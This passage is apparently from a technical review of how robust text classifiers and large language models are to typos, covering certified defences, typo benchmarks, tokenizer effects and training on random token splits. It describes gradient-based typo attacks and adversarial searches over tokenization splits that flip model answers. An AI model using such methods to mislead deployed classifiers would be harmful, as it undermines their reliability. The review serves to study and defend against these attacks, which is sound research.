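Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, obtained a guarantee by computing limits on what each layer of a network can output. Their attacker may replace up to three letters of a film review with letters from adjacent keys. Huang and colleagues take the embeddings of every version with one replacement and stretch each change threefold, so that the region between these points also covers three replacements. They then find the lowest and highest value of each unit in the first layer and use interval arithmetic to compute limits for the later layers. For example, if one input lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 3, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must give a value between −1 and 4. They certify a review if the lower limit on the correct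 label's score exceeds the upper limit on the other label's score. The limits are usually much too wide, so they added a term to the training loss that penalises bad worst-case scores.

They compared this training with three alternatives. Their attack used gradients to choose letter replacements, and they also checked every permitted change:

| Training | Unaltered | Gradient attack | Every change |
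|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Adversarial training does slightly better than certified training against the attack, but the exhaustive check shows that adversarial training's real robustness is about a third of the attack's estimate. In one review, changing *seen* to *sern* in "you've seen them a million times" flipped the label, and the attack missed it.

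Jones and colleagues compare RobEn's robust accuracy of 80.7% on film reviews with 74.9% for Huang and colleagues' certified training. The second figure should be 73.1%, because 74.9% is the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. Huang and colleagues also test against a different attacker, which can change a word's first letter, as in *your* to *tour*, but cannot insert or delete letters or alter every word. RobEn's attacker can do all of these except change a first letter.

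Much of RobEn's lead comes from BERT, which certified training can't use. A typo can change how many tokens BERT receives, but interval bounds need an input of fixed length. The bounds also widen with every layer, and Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks.

### Keeping more of the meaning

Later systems tried to avoid RobEn's losses on clean text. Nguyen and Chen's FiRo also starts from groups of similar words, but it uses context to choose a word from the group. For each word in the text, it lists the known words within one edit, usually fewer than 100. It represents the word by a vector $h_i$ built from its letters, mixes in the vectors of the two neighbouring words,

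$$c_i = \alpha h_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)(h_{i-1} + h_{i+1}),$$

and picks the listed word that best matches $c_i$. The weight $\alpha$ is learned in training. Using only two neighbours limits how far the effect of a typo can spread.

Nguyen and Chen used random edits to make ten increasingly noisy copies of each sentence. FiRo's output matched the original words 91.0% of the time and RobEn's 67.8%. FiRo's output also varied slightly less between copies, scoring 0.962 for consistency compared with RobEn's 0.931.

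When an attacker could query the complete system without limit, FiRo did better at first, but RobEn overtook it after three or five changed words, depending on how BERT was trained. FiRo is probably the better choice for accidental typos, but it offers no guarantee.

*MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) leaves BERT unchanged but replaces its tokenizer and embedding table with a small network that takes letters as input. For each letter, the network predicts whether a subword ends there and, if so, which vector to pass to BERT. Jezabek and Singh trained it on misspelled sentences to reproduce the vectors of the correctly spelled originals. The network doesn't have to choose a single word, so it can give an ambiguous typo a vector between those of two candidate words.

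Their attack altered up to ten of the words that best indicate a review's label, with up to four tries per word. Each cell gives accuracy on clean text, then under attack with typos, then under attack with typos and added or deleted spaces:

| Reviews | BERT | RobEn, agglomerative | MockingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, full reviews | 88.0 / 60.6 / 58.6 | 78.6 / 72.0 / 53.8 | 86.8 / 70.6 / 69.0 |
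| Films, single sentences | 91.4 / 42.2 / 38.8 | 75.8 / 72.6 / 33.8 | 86.2 / 57.0 / 56.8 |
| Businesses on Yelp | 95.2 / 71.2 / 70.4 | 90.4 / 86.4 / 71.0 | 95.2 / 88.6 / 89.8 |

MockingBERT loses much less accuracy than RobEn on clean text and roughly matches it against typos in longer reviews. RobEn is far more accurate against typos in single sentences, where each word matters more. But RobEn's guarantee doesn't cover changes to spaces, and its accuracy on single sentences fell below plain BERT's when the attacker could make them. MockingBERT remained robust because its training included spacing errors. However, its scores only measure accuracy under an attack limited to 40 queries per review, not guaranteed accuracy.

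### Guarantees since 2025

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify a classifier against any insertion, deletion or replacement of characters, including changes to spaces and first letters. They limit how far one edit can move the network's scores. If the chosen label leads another by $g$, and one edit can change that lead by at most $G$, the label is safe from that rival for

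$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits. The smallest such number over all rival labels gives the certificate, which takes a single run of the network.

The guarantee is broad but weak. When sorting news into four topics, the network had a standard accuracy of 74.8% and a certified accuracy of 38.8% against one edit and 13.9% against two. Checking every possible single edit gave a robust accuracy of 62.1%, so the certificate failed to cover more than a third of the robust examples. Computing the certificate took about 0.01 seconds per text, while the full check took 29 seconds. Restricting the scores also lowered standard accuracy on film reviews from 86–89% to 63–67%. The method doesn't cover transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current large language models, and nobody has worked out how to bound the effect of a tokenizer.

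Randomized smoothing works with transformers because it needs only their outputs. It runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. If two texts differ by only a few edits, their altered copies overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can change. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the copies by deleting random words, and deletes a larger share from longer texts. Compared with earlier smoothing methods, it certified robustness to more than 50% more edits on average and lowered accuracy on clean text by at most 2 points. The guarantee is probabilistic, and the method uses 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the certificate.

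*AdaptDel* counts edits in whole words, so a misspelled word counts as one edit, however bad the misspelling. This covers typos that RobEn excludes, but it can't cover a typo in every word, because that would count as replacing the entire text. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to large language models, aiming to certify them against changes that preserve meaning.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) show that such guarantees weaken quickly as the number of edits grows. With smoothing, a RoBERTa news classifier's certified accuracy fell from 84.7% against one edit to 60.3% against three and 14.5% against five. They count edits in tokens, so a typo that changes how a word splits may count as several edits. Smoothing often needs about 2,000 runs per input, so they trained a shortcut that decides in one run whether to certify an input.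 The shortcut limits only the average share of inputs it wrongly certifies, which is capped at 5% by default. Its certified accuracy against three inserted tokens was 23.5%.

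## What typos cost large language models, and the tokenizer's part in it

Robustness guarantees are rare for large language models, so most of what researchers know about how typos affect them comes from adding random typos to a standard test and counting how many more questions a model gets wrong. The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the task, and part of it is explained by how the tokenizer splits misspelled words.

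### Classification holds up better than mathematics

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in 12 languages. Its typos came from MulTypo, a program that imitates someone typing on each language's keyboard. MulTypo makes the same four kinds of typo as Pruthi and colleagues' attacker, but swaps neighbouring letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. It favours long words, where people make more mistakes, and never alters numbers, whether written as digits or words. In 11 of the 12 languages, readers found its typos more natural than those of a program that ignored the keyboard.

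With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models did almost as well as without typos on XNLI, which, like MNLI, tests logical relations between sentences. Even with seven typos for every ten words, the OLMo models lost fewer than 10 points. Typos lowered scores more on school mathematics problems. The Gemma models' average fell from about 48% to 33% with four typos per ten words, and the Qwen models' fell from about 40% to 27% with seven. Accuracy also dropped on 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, which need much longer reasoning.

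Typos lower models' scores more in some languages than in others. With one typo per ten words, the Qwen models lost 5.6% of their average score in English and 17.5% in Bengali. The Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian, while their English score rose slightly. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap between scores on clean and misspelled text either.

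How much typos lower a model's score depends heavily on their source. With seven typos per ten words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 38.8% on mathematics when MulTypo made the typos, 16.4% when they came from Wikipedia's edit history, and 12.0% when a program made them without regard to keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training data contained similar ones. This doesn't explain why real errors from Wikipedia did so much more harm than MulTypo's imitations. Part of the difference may arise because the Wikipedia list also includes some words replaced by others with a different meaning. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which probably helps in mathematics.

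### Keyboard errors, swapped letters and filler words

Zhu and colleagues, who found no dependable benefit from correcting typos, also measured the damage on a larger scale. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples per task, and repeated each test three times. The noise was a keyboard error or a letter swap in some of the words, or filler such as *um* and *you know*. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the four models, with a noise rate of 10%:

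| Task | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 87.8 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| Everyday physics | 89.2 | 72.5 | 72.1 | 88.4 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 86.3 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 87.3 |
| School mathematics | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |

Filler lengthened the prompt but made almost no difference. Mathematics scores dropped most with swaps, partly because some swaps occurred inside numbers. At a noise rate of 30%, the four models' average in mathematics fell from 68.6% to 11.2% with swaps and to 19.1% with keyboard errors. Keyboard errors harmed everyday physics and text continuation slightly more than they did mathematics.

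### Does thinking longer help?

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the newest proprietary model in the study, can answer at once or reason at length first, depending on a setting. One might expect the extra reasoning to help it work out what a misspelled question meant. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite on 100 questions per task. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on clean text, with keyboard errors in 10% of words, and with swaps in 10% of words:

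| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 88 / 77 / 87 | 89 / 70 / 86 |
| Everyday physics | 95 / 79 / 88 | 91 / 83 / 90 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 83 / 77 / 86 | 86 / 63 / 78 |
| School mathematics | 97 / 93 / 82 | 96 / 87 / 73 |
| Average | 90.8 / 81.5 / 85.8 | 90.5 / 75.8 / 81.8 |

Keyboard errors lowered the model's score by an average of 9.3 points with thinking off and 14.7 points with thinking on. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. The evidence for this is weak. Across all 400 questions, the errors led the model to lose 22 more correct answers with thinking on than with it off, and 17 of these came from the text-continuation task. In everyday physics, the model lost fewer with thinking on.

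The older GPT-4o gave a more encouraging result. Writing out its reasoning raised its mathematics score from 42% to 90% on clean problems and from 40% to 70% on problems with swapped letters. Swapped letters still lowered its score when it reasoned.

### Size is an unreliable guide

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question but not in the answer choices. The table shows seven of the models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four choices per question. Guessing scores 25% on average, so a weak model has less accuracy to lose. The last column therefore gives the accuracy lost with typos in 50% of the words as a share of the model's lead over guessing.

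| Model | Parameters | Clean | 10% | 50% | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1 billion | 46.0 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 2 billion | 56.9 | 55.9 | 52.3 | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 4 billion | 68.7 | 65.9 | 58.1 | 24% |
| Gemma-7B | 7 billion | 61.8 | 61.0 | 58.3 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 68.0 | 66.2 | 60.9 | 17% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 13 billion | 53.1 | 51.8 | 47.0 | 22% |
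| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 76.9 | 74.6 | 70.1 | 13% |

Larger models in this group didn't consistently lose less, but the models also differ in other ways, including their training text and tokenizers. Comparisons within one family are fairer, and in those the larger models usually lost less. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with one typo per ten words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. OLMo showed the same pattern, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Even Llama-3.3, with 70 billion parameters, lost 13 points in mathematics when Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in 10% of words.

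Kodavali and Singh found no trend on GPQA, a set of very difficult four-choice science questions, and suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the effect of typos. A simpler explanation is that most of the models were already close to guessing, so typos could hardly lower their scores. Seven of the 12 scored below 30% on clean questions, where guessing would score about 25%. With typos in half the words, the changes in those seven scores ranged from a 0.2-point drop to a 2.2-point rise. Phi-4 and Phi-3.5-mini, which started at 41.3% and 33.5%, lost 2.5 and 5.1 points.

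On another test, MMLU-Pro, Kodavali and Singh count the two smallest Gemma models as the most robust because they scored higher with typos than without. One of them scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% with typos in 10% of words. These questions have up to ten choices, so 7.4% is worse than guessing. The clean run probably had a fault, such as a failure to extract the model's answers, so its score can't be used to judge robustness.

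### Broken words inside the model

Zhu and colleagues blame fragmentation, in which a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. This fits the finding that filler words are harmless, since they add tokens but leave the other words whole. To separate the effect of fragmentation from that of length, they tested Llama-3.1-8B on several versions of 500 mathematics problems. It scored 69.4% on clean text, 66.2% with padding, and 64.2% with keyboard errors that made the text as long as the padded version. Swapped letters broke up the words as much as keyboard errors did, but the model scored 68.2% with them, higher than with padding. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to their explanation.

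They also analysed 4,160 examples that the models had solved on clean text. The more the typos had fragmented an example's words, the more likely the model was to fail it, even after adjusting for length. But noise rates varied between examples, and heavier noise both fragments more words and hides more information, so part of this link would exist regardless of the tokenizer.

Errors that imitate text-scanning software fragmented mathematics problems more than swapped letters did, yet the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps, compared with 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragments do harm mainly when the model has rarely seen them. The test had only 100 questions per task, but a 12-point difference is hard to attribute to chance alone.

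Fragments also change where a model directs its attention. With swaps in 30% of words, Qwen3.5-9B gave 53% of its attention weight to damaged tokens. When Zhu and colleagues reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attention to tokens with unusual vectors, accuracy fell by up to 31 points. The model evidently uses the fragments to infer the intended words.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran models on misspelled mathematics problems but inserted the attention pattern, the embeddings, or both from the clean text. For Llama-3.1-8B, swapped letters had lowered its score by 34 points. Clean embeddings recovered 56% of that loss, and clean embeddings with clean attention recovered 71%. Clean attention alone made the loss worse, because it directed the model to the right places in the text, which still held the wrong tokens. In the three other models, clean embeddings alone did not reliably improve scores.

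### Where the typo falls

The damage also depends on which words get the typos. Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems that contain an irrelevant sentence and put swaps either in the text needed for the solution or in an equally long irrelevant part. Typos in the needed text lowered scores by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for typos in the irrelevant text. An attacker can target the needed text, whereas a program that places typos at random spreads them over both.

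In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random token replacements with ones chosen to raise the model's prediction error, using four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. At randomly selected positions in a text, their attack used gradients to find the 50 tokens that seemed most likely to raise this error, tried them all and kept the one that raised it most. For comparison, they put random tokens at the positions the attack had changed. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more in all six models.

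### A decay curve for each kind of noise

Tao and colleagues looked for a general rule behind these losses. They began with nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector so that, for example, a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. They scored the models by $\rho$, the rank correlation between the models' similarity ratings for pairs of sentences and people's ratings.

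One kind of noise, word dropout, deletes each word with probability $r$. The other replaces each character with a random one with probability $r$. For both, Tao and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\frac{\rho(r)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-kr} + (1-A).$$

The left side is the share of the clean score that remains. The decay rate $k$ sets how fast the score falls, and $1-A$ is the share that noise never removes. For all nine models $A$ was about 1, so the curve is roughly $e^{-kr}$.

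Under word dropout, $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57 for all nine models, although they span four architectures and range from 23 million to 335 million parameters. With $k = 1.5$, deleting one word in ten leaves $e^{-0.15}$, or 86%, of the score. Under character noise, $k$ ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, so replacing one character in ten should leave $e^{-0.568}$, or 57%, of the score in the most robust model and $e^{-0.87}$, or 42%, in the least robust.

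| | Word dropout | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate $k$ | 1.41 to 1.57 | 5.68 to 8.70 |
| Score left at $r = 0.1$, from the curve | 85% to 87% | 42% to 57% |
| Score left at $r = 0.1$, measured | 87% to 89% | 51% to 63% |
| Noise rate that halves the score, from the curve | 44% to 49% | 8% to 12% |

The curve somewhat overstates the harm from light character noise, but the measurements follow the same pattern. The nine models respond almost identically to missing words, but their responses to wrong characters vary quite a bit.

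The two decay rates are not directly comparable, because $r$ applies to each word in word dropout and to each character in character noise. When $r$ is 0.1, a five-letter word has a $0.9^5 = 59\%$ chance of staying intact under character noise, so about 41% of such words contain an error. Word dropout at the same rate affects only 10% of words. This explains part of the steeper fall under character noise, but not why the steepness differs between models.

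### What brings the models together

Tao and colleagues attribute the nine models' agreement on missing words to their contrastive training, which, like LOVE's, pulls vectors that belong together closer and pushes others apart. To test this, they took eight language models without such training, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose decay rates under word dropout ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. They then gave all eight the same contrastive training on 50,000 pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other. Afterwards the decay rates lay between 1.41 and 1.57, the same range as for the first nine models.

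This is good evidence that the training, rather than the architecture, produces the common curve. The same training brought the models' curves only partly together under character noise. Their spread, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 29.7% to 13.0% under character noise and from 14.3% to 2.8% under word dropout.

A large language model predicts the next token instead of producing a sentence vector, so Tao and colleagues needed a different measure for these models. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each model's next-token probabilities after clean text and after noisy text. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. They tested 18 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences.

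These models' reactions also varied less for missing words (a spread of 2.0%) than for character noise (4.8%). Even the larger spread is small enough for useful predictions, since Tao and colleagues were off by only 3.5% on average when they predicted each model's reaction to character noise from the average of the others. They predicted probabilities, though, so a developer can't tell from the predictions how many answers a model will get wrong.

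### Counting the changed tokens

To explain why the models differ in how they handle character-level noise, Tao and colleagues measured token-edit distance. This is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the clean sequence into the noisy one, divided by the length of the clean sequence. In the earlier example of *misspelling*, swapping two letters turned three tokens into four different ones, which takes four edits (three replacements and one insertion), while deleting the whole word would take only three. The difference is greater for a common word that is a single token, because deleting it takes one edit, while a typo may replace it with several tokens.

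At a noise rate of 10%, character noise produced 6 to 10 times the token-edit distance of word dropout in the five tokenizers tested. The ratio fell to about 4 at higher rates. Much of this gap comes from how the rate is counted, since character noise affects far more words at the same rate. The difference per edit is smaller, with one wrong character changing 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average and one deleted word changing 1.0 to 1.7.

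Tokenizers split misspelled words differently, so the same typo can give two models very different token sequences. A missing word leaves the remaining tokens unchanged for every model. Under character noise, the spread across all nine embedding models was 14.2%, but it was only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups whose models shared a tokenizer. Models in these groups also tend to share an architecture, which could be another reason they behave alike.

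In a further experiment, Tao and colleagues kept the share of wrong characters constant but grouped them into blocks, so that they affected fewer words. As the blocks grew from 1 character to 12, the token-edit distance halved and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that token-edit distance is an incomplete explanation. When both change the same number of tokens, deleting a word moves the sentence's vector about three times as far as getting a character wrong, presumably because a misspelling leaves some of the word's meaning visible. They observed the link with tokenization in their measurements but have not derived it from theory, and they tested it only in English.

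Two more results in their tables count against the explanation. Character noise disturbed the tokenizer of the T5-based embedding model most, yet that model had the lowest decay rate of the nine. The seven Qwen2.5 models in the study share a tokenizer, but at a 10% noise rate their divergences ranged from 0.27 to 0.36, which is most of the range for all 18 language models. Tokenizers may help explain why models differ, but counting changed tokens isn't enough to predict which model will be most robust to typos.

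### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

A cleaner test changes only the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) did this by training 14 models of about a billion parameters each, every one with a different existing tokenizer, such as those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. All the models had the same architecture and drew on the same collection of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Tokens that occurred in several vocabularies started training with the same vectors.

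The test consists of easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, which native speakers altered in ways that occur in real writing. Altıntaş and colleagues report the relative drop,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}},$$

so a fall from 80% to 68% counts as a drop of 15%. In the table, noise means typos, scanning errors, spacing errors and lookalike letters, while styled characters are special symbols that resemble ordinary letters, such as letters in circles. The average covers these and several other changes, including grammatical errors and missing accents.

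| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Styled characters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 10% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 11% | 20% | 61% | 22% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 12% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 16% | 19% | 55% | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 14% | 21% | 53% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 15% | 24% | 59% | 26% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 19% | 25% | 58% | 26% |

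The choice of tokenizer can almost double the loss from noise in English, from 10% to 19%, but none of the 14 tokenizers prevents the loss. A large vocabulary doesn't consistently help. TokenMonster did best overall with one of the smallest vocabularies, learned from English text alone. Unlike most tokenizers, it uses the same token for *hello* at the start of a text and *hello* after a space. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes it robust, though they have not tested this separately. The model with this tokenizer was also less accurate on clean questions.

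Noise lowered performance by an average of 21% outside English, compared with 15% in English. In one Turkish example, the space in *gün sayısı* ("number of days") is missing, and Llama's tokenizer splits the result into *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*. The first two pieces mean nothing, and the last two happen to be the Turkish words for "moon" and "heat".

Styled characters show most clearly how a tokenizer can cause or prevent a failure. Most models lose more than half of their accuracy on them, but XGLM loses only 11% because its tokenizer converts them to plain letters before doing anything else. This conversion also means that XGLM can never write styled characters.

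Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with Llama's tokenizer. The average drop was 26% for the models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% for the model with 7 billion. Making the model 23 times larger reduced the drop by 4 percentage points, while replacing Llama's tokenizer with TokenMonster in the 1-billion-parameter model reduced it by 9. Size helped mainly in the noise category, which fits the mixed results from typo benchmarks.

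The 14 models also differ in how much text they trained on. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, but some tokenizers produce longer tokens than others, so the amount of text ranged from 100 to 477 gigabytes. Four models trained on equal amounts of text gave similar results for robustness. A bigger limitation is that existing tokenizers differ in many ways at once, including their vocabularies, their algorithms and their treatment of spaces and numbers. TokSuite can therefore show that the tokenizer matters, but usually not which feature is responsible.

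### Training recent models on noisy text

Developers who can't change the tokenizer can still train on noisy text, as Belinkov and Bisk did with their translation system. Tao and colleagues tried this on two Qwen2.5 models while teaching them to classify news articles and film reviews. They replaced random characters in some of the training texts and compared the results with the same training on clean text. Each cell gives accuracy after clean training, then after noisy training:

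| Model and task | Clean text | 5% of characters wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, news | 67 / 68 | 68 / 65 | 67 / 69 | 62 / 67 | 46 / 59 |
| 1.5 billion, reviews | 90 / 87 | 85 / 83 | 79 / 77 | 71 / 68 | 57 / 62 |
| 7 billion, news | 76 / 72 | 78 / 73 | 76 / 73 | 76 / 71 | 61 / 66 |
| 7 billion, reviews | 91 / 91 | 88 / 89 | 83 / 88 | 71 / 77 | 55 / 74 |

Tao and colleagues highlight the 19-point gain in the bottom right corner. Noisy training lowered accuracy on clean text by 3 points in one row and 4 in another, so their description of it as essentially unchanged is true only of the other two rows.

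They also trained several language models further on noisy text and measured how much noise changed their predictions. Training on character noise lowered the average divergence under that noise from 0.30 to 0.17, and training on texts with missing words lowered it just as much. That result is surprising because Belinkov and Bisk found that training on one kind of noise seldom helped with another. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with learning to read misspelled words. The spread between the models' reactions to character noise also rose, from 4.9% to about 12%.

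The gains in the table are largest at noise rates that few users would produce. With 30% of characters wrong, about five in six five-letter words contain an error. With 5% wrong, about one in four do. At that lower rate, noisy training reduced accuracy in three of the four rows and raised it by one point in the other.

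## Training on many ways of cutting the same word

Another way to make a model robust to typos is to keep the training text correctly spelled and vary only how the tokenizer splits it. A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time, so a model may read *unrelated* thousands of times as one token and never as *un*, *rel* and *ated*. When a typo breaks the word up, the model gets pieces it has rarely seen. The typo should do less damage if the model has already seen the word in pieces during training.

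This argument involves two claims. The first is that the model learns to tolerate a new split of the same letters. The second is that this tolerance carries over to words whose letters have changed, so that some of the pieces are wrong. Most of the experiments test only the first claim.

### Drawing splits at random

The method began in machine translation with Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*. One vocabulary usually allows many splits of a text. "Hello World" can become *Hell*, *o* and *world*, or *H*, *ello* and *world*, and a translation system receives these as completely different inputs. Kudo estimated a probability $p$ for every subword and defined the probability of a split $x$ with $M$ subwords as

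$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(x_i).$$

Each time a sentence appears in training, the program draws one of its splits with probability proportional to $P(x)^{\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes it draw unlikely splits more often. If one split is 100 times as probable as another, the program draws it 100 times as often when $\alpha = 1$, but only 1.6 times as often when $\alpha = 0.1$.

Training on many ways of cutting the same word raised translation scores by one or two BLEU points in most language pairs, and it helped more on text unlike the training data. A German-to-English system's score on patents rose from 22.74 to 32.66. Kudo did not test misspelled text separately.

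### BPE-dropout by hand

Kudo's method needs its own tokenizer. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) showed that ordinary BPE can also produce varied splits. At each step, the algorithm lists the possible merges, skips each one with probability $p$ (usually 0.1), and applies the highest-priority merge that remains. It stops when none remain. A skip lasts for only one step, so a skipped merge may still be applied later.

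Without skips, BPE merges the letters of *unrelated* into a single token in eight steps. Here is a run in which two skips affect what happens:

| Step | Skipped | Carried out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | u, n, r, e, l, a, t, e, d |
| 1 | | r + e | u, n, re, l, a, t, e, d |
| 2 | | a + t | u, n, re, l, at, e, d |
| 3 | e + d | u + n | un, re, l, at, e, d |
| 4 | | e + d | un, re, l, at, ed |
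| 5 | | at + ed | un, re, l, ated |
| 6 | | re + l | un, rel, ated |
| 7 | rel + ated | none | un, rel, ated |

The skip in step 3 only changed the order of the merges, but the skip in step 7 ended the run because no other merge was possible. When $p$ is 0.1, a run that reaches this point has a 10% chance of stopping there. After training, the system goes back to ordinary BPE.

BPE-dropout also changed the embeddings. The nearest neighbours of the rare token *comptroll* included *icial* and *supervis* with ordinary BPE, but *comptroller* and *controll* with BPE-dropout.

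Provilkov and colleagues then tested their systems on misspelled text, with a 10% chance that each word would lose a letter, gain one or have one replaced. None of the systems had trained on added typos. Each cell gives the BLEU score on clean text, the score on misspelled text and the difference:

| Translation | Ordinary BPE | BPE-dropout |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.41 / 24.45 / 2.96 | 28.01 / 26.03 / 1.98 |
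| German to English | 32.69 / 29.71 / 2.98 | 34.19 / 32.03 / 2.16 |
| English to French, 4 million sentences | 33.38 / 30.30 / 3.08 | 33.85 / 32.13 / 1.72 |
| English to French, 16 million sentences | 34.37 / 31.23 / 3.14 | 34.82 / 32.94 / 1.88 |

BPE-dropout reduced the drop in score caused by typos by 28% to 44%, which directly supports the second claim. But the typos were random, so the test doesn't measure resistance to an attacker. Scores on clean text also rose, except with 16 million sentences, where varying the splits in both languages lowered the score from 34.37 to 33.66. The table therefore uses a system that varied only the English side. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) adapted the idea to WordPiece by randomly dropping entries from the vocabulary.

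### Random and chosen splits in a language model

BPE-dropout can produce tokens that an existing language model's vocabulary lacks. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting from the tokenizer's normal output. It picks a random token, replaces it with two shorter tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same text, and repeats this a set number of times. The researchers wanted models to get better at questions about letters, such as which of four words ends in *ad*.

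*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, from April 2026, tested whether such training also makes models robust. The researchers first noticed that StochasTok cannot produce every split. If the vocabulary contains neither *revol* nor *volution*, StochasTok can't split *revolution* into *re*, *vol* and *ution*, because it would have to create one of them first. It also favours some of the splits it can produce.

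They designed two alternatives. StochasTok-uni sets the number of cuts in each token, then samples uniformly from all splits of the token with that many cuts. Uniform-k samples uniformly from all splits of the whole text at a fixed distance from the standard one, and its new tokens can cross the standard token boundaries.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on the letter questions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These are the percentages of correct answers when training added about one cut per token:

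| Splits in fine-tuning | Tested on standard splits | Tested on random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| StochasTok | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| StochasTok-uni | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| Uniform-k | 94.8 | 97.6 |

Two of the models did better on random splits than on standard ones, probably because smaller pieces make letters easier to identify. When training used only one split per ten tokens, random splits lowered accuracy by 11.7 points for StochasTok and 4.8 for Uniform-k.

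The researchers also tested the models on splits chosen by an adversary. Their attack tries splits close to the current one, keeps the one that most favours a wrong answer over the right one, and repeats. It lowered the accuracy of the model trained on standard splits from 94.0% to 6.1%, but left the Uniform-k model at 69.6%. Training on random splits therefore gave considerable protection against adversarial ones, whereas training on random typos had made BERT easier to attack in Pruthi and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Uniform-k samples widely from the same splits the attacker searches.

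The 69.6% is the model's accuracy under this attack, and a better search might lower it. The researchers also attacked a much smaller model that had seen some random splits in pre-training but only standard ones in fine-tuning. On another set of letter tasks, its accuracy was 27% when the search began from the standard split and 9% when it began from a random one. This kind of attack requires feeding tokens directly into the model, because someone who can only send text has to accept the tokenizer's split.

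One experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on a wider range of splits, although the researchers attribute it to sampling splits evenly. Models whose training could reach more splits held up better when the attack searched more widely. Making the probabilities more even without adding new splits brought no significant improvement.

Some robustness is possible without any training. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples in its prompt, followed by a randomly split question. It answered 70.3% of the letter questions correctly when the examples had standard splits, and 81.8% when StochasTok had split them too. Under attack, with five examples, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 50.4%. The gains were smaller on other kinds of questions, such as school science questions with random splits, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 74.0%.

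### The cost on ordinary text

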